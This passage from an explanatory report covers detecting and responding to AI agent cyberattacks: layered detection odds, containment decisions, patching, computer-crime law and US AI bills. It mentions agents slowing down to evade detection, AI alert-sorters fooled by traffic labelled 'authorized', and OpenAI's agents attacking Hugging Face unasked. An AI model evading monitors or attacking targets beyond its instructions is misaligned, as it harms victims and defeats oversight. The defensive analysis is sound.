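| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 84% | 65% |
| 5% | 69% | 48% | 16% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 4% |
| 20% | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |

An attacker who keeps trying will eventually get through even five barriers if nobody is watching. If defenders notice one failed attempt in twenty, going from two barriers to five cuts the attacker's chance of success from 48% to 16%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite more detailed modelling by Lohn, which also found that modest improvements in detection sharply reduce that chance.

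The table assumes that an attacker who is thrown out stays out. If an attacker can start again from a new address and runs ten separate campaigns, each with a 16% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 82%. Defenders therefore also have to fix any weakness the attacker found before being caught.

Agents are fairly easy to notice at present. CISA advises looking for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. It also recommends keeping logs on a separate, protected system so an intruder can't tamper with them.

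Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, are more sceptical about speed as a warning sign. They interviewed 14 experts on how to detect AI systems operating outside human control, and rated activity at an inhuman pace as a weak signal because it is easy to mimic. Fast activity is still worth watching for, because a burst of failed logins deserves attention whether an agent or an ordinary script caused it. The researchers considered traffic to AI companies' servers a better signal. It may reveal an agent running on the victim's own machine, but the victim never sees that traffic if the scaffold runs on the attacker's server.

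The NCSC warns that later frameworks may be quieter. An agent could avoid bursts of requests by slowing down, but this would give the system's owner longer to install a fix or notice other signs of the attack. A thousand requests at one every five minutes take about three and a half days. An attacker who isn't in a hurry could accept the delay, and an agent can keep up a slow attack more easily than a person can. Johnson also reports that hackers increasingly build new malicious software for each target, which makes it harder for investigators to recognise a group by its tools.

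### Deciding before the attack

An alert stops an intruder only if somebody acts on it, and some intrusions now go from first entry to data theft in minutes. Roth, quoted by Zorz, says an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a working system offline "can still take an hour".

CISA advises each organisation to decide in advance how it will contain an attack. Managers should approve measures such as disconnecting a server, staff should test them, and the organisation should name the people who may carry them out. It should also rehearse the response, including how to preserve evidence.

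When to disconnect depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If an unnecessary disconnection costs $5,000 and a timely one prevents a loss of $200,000, disconnecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 2.5%. If an unnecessary disconnection costs $100,000, the threshold rises to 50%. A hospital faces a much harder choice, because either mistake could kill patients. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study that associated ransomware attacks on hospitals with a 34 to 38% rise in deaths among their patients. A hospital might let an automatic system disconnect an office computer immediately but require a person to decide about equipment on a ward.

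### Detection-in-depth

A single organisation sees only the part of an attack that reaches its own network. In May 2026 Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed a strategy they call detection-in-depth, which combines several imperfect ways of detecting agents, run by different organisations. It has three functions:

- **Discovery** produces new signs of agents' activity, for example through honeypots and agent identifiers.
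- **Analysis** establishes whether the activity is malicious and how the attack works.
- **Coordination** combines what different organisations have seen, to show whether separate incidents belong to one campaign.

For analysis, they want AI systems to filter, rank and interpret alerts, because human teams already struggle with the volume. They ask AI companies whose models are good at hacking to develop and test such tools with defenders. An AI that reads alerts could itself become a target, since a system that doesn't check carefully might accept attack traffic as legitimate if it is labelled "authorized".

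Part of this already exists. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes a Microsoft product that turns a published article about a threat into checks for exposure, detection rules and a ranked list of fixes. This is Microsoft's own description, and it covers preparing for attacks more than sorting live alerts.

Coordination would require a new common format for alerts about agents, so that a bank's software can use a warning from an AI company straight away. It would also require a new Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), where AI companies, cloud companies and others would pool signals and coordinate action against attackers. Its model is the Global Signal Exchange, an existing service for sharing signs of online fraud.

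The case for an exchange is that attackers can divide their work between models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues on writing malicious code. Llama 70B, an open-weight model, and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 43% of the time when used together, compared with 3% for either model alone. Someone who could match the requests sent to the two models with a burst of activity at a victim's network might recognise the attack.

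Such matching is limited when the attacker runs every model privately, because there are no requests to share and the exchange has to rely on cloud companies and victims. Companies may also hesitate to tell competitors about their customers or their own failures, and privacy law may forbid some sharing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept these limits and treat the exchange as an addition to each organisation's own detection.

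| Measure | Stage reached | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI that turns threat reports into checks and fixes | A Microsoft product | Pulapaka |
| Large networks of ordinary honeypots | In use, for example Amazon's MadPot | Mittelsteadt and colleagues |
| AI that sorts alerts about agents | Proposed for joint development and testing | Mittelsteadt and colleagues |
| Common alert format for agents | Proposed in May 2026 | Mittelsteadt and colleagues |
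| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange | Proposed in May 2026 | Mittelsteadt and colleagues |

Governments are asking victims to report more quickly, but officials share less in return. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI director, Kash Patel, promoted a six-step programme called Countershift on 1 December, partly to make reporting simpler. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies such attacks had affected.

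### The race to repair

AI also helps defenders find software flaws, but everyone who uses the software then has to install the fixes. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws hidden for years.

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had about two months before the public got a comparable model, and perhaps four to seven months, going by the usual lag of open-weight models, before attackers could expect an open-weight equivalent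 without such safeguards.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, which raised doubt about how useful it was to defenders. Defenders need to find flaws first, although a working exploit also helps them decide which to fix soonest. Organisations outside the programme benefited only when a software maker released a fix and they installed it.

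The PHP flaws of October 2026 put far more organisations under pressure at once. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), news of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation.

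Whether five days is long enough depends on how quickly owners act. If half of the sites still at risk installed a fix each day, about 3% would remain at risk after five days, compared with about 61% if each halving took a week. So many websites use PHP that even 3% of them would be a large number, and an agent that searches exhaustively could look for all of them. Owners who don't know that they run the software, or who have nobody to update it, are the most likely to be late.

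The NCSC wants organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies. But an update can break other programs, and testing it first takes time. Johnson reports that American policymakers were already concerned about outages that seemed to come partly from the widespread patching of flaws found with AI. CISA advises owners to fix the highest-risk flaws first and, if they can't patch promptly, to consider taking the system offline or protecting it in another way.

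Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does great damage but also clears the undergrowth that feeds fires. The comparison suits an organisation that survives an attack and replaces its old systems, but it is less apt for a small company that an attack puts out of business.

### What is already a crime

Governments don't need a new offence to prosecute someone who uses an agent to break into a computer. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 both cover unauthorised access, whatever tool the intruder uses. The American law also covers deliberate damage and extortion. A person who uses an agent to attack a hospital's computers and demands a ransom is in much the same legal position as one who types the commands by hand.

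Intent is harder to prove if the instructions are vague. Suppose a user tells an agent only to make money, and it robs a company. Prosecutors would have to show that the user meant it to break in, or at least knew that it would. The Skynet instructions described the crimes in detail, which would make intent easier to prove.

The larger problem is reaching the suspect. The Record reported in November 2026 that Italy had extradited a Kazakh ransomware suspect, so wanted criminals can risk extradition when they travel abroad. But Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and a government is unlikely to hand over hackers who work for it.

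When police can't arrest a gang's leader, governments can impose sanctions. In 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned LockBit's leader, so a victim who paid him could be breaking the law. Sanctions can reduce a gang's income even if its leader stays free, but they do nothing against a spy who wants no payment.

Evidence also disappears quickly. An ARTEX console may be gone within days, while getting evidence from another country can take months. Fast reporting and well-kept logs therefore help police as well as the victim.

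### Is it a crime to publish an attack framework?

Whether publishing a malicious tool is a crime depends on the country and on what the publisher knew or intended. The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a tool while believing that it is likely to be used in computer crime. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to outlaw tools designed mainly for such crimes, but exempts authorised testing. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2009 that the German offence does not cover tools with both lawful and criminal uses. China's criminal law prohibits supplying tools made specially for intrusion, and knowingly supplying other tools to intruders.

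The United States has no general law against publishing hacking tools. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the constitution's protection of free speech covers source code. Prosecutors can still charge someone who deliberately helps criminals. In 2018 a court sentenced Taylor Huddleston to 33 months in prison over NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. He had sold it on a hacking forum and admitted knowing that some buyers intended to use it for crime.

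ARTEX's developer would probably be harder to convict under rules like these, because they published the code for authorised testing and withdrew it after the abuse became known. Someone who sells a version to customers they know to be criminals has a much weaker defence. The seller also leaves payment records, unlike an anonymous volunteer who copies free code.

### Should it be one?

Security researchers have practical reasons for keeping attack tools open. Testers need to try what an attacker would, and free tools let small organisations do this without paying for a commercial product. Defenders can also study public code, as they did when they used ARTEX's browser-tab icon to find its consoles. A ban would restrict honest researchers, but criminals would keep sharing copies.

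An earlier attempt at restriction supports their concern. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries, agreed to control "intrusion software". When the US government proposed rules to carry this out in 2015, researchers and companies objected that they might need a licence just to discuss a flaw with colleagues abroad. The government dropped its proposal and renegotiated, and in 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The agreement doesn't cover freely available software, so it would not have stopped the release of ARTEX.

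The argument for restriction is that a release can't be undone, as ARTEX's developer found, so the law can prevent this kind of harm only by influencing the developer before publication.

The NCSC's comments partly support both sides. Martin quotes the agency as finding that the tools provide "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get, which suggests that a ban would achieve little. But the agency also describes "an uplift in capability", because agents work faster, search more thoroughly and cost less. A free framework can therefore increase the number of victims even if it contains no new techniques.

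A general ban on publishing frameworks seems likely to do more harm than good. At least eight are already public, and a ban would mainly deter law-abiding developers. Prosecuting people who knowingly supply criminals, including resellers of stolen access to AI models, would do less harm to research. Developers could also release a powerful new framework to verified testers first. This would slow its spread, although one leaked copy could end the delay.

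### What the American bills would change

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

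The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest on liability by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule fits the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. It fits an extortionist's agent less well, because that agent does what its operator intends. Victims of deliberate misuse might gain nothing unless lawmakers define "unintended" from the developer's point of view.

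The proposals also concern models, so they might not apply to someone who publishes only a scaffold such as ARTEX. Blocking a model could keep an American company from releasing dangerous weights, but anyone could still download weights published abroad. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.
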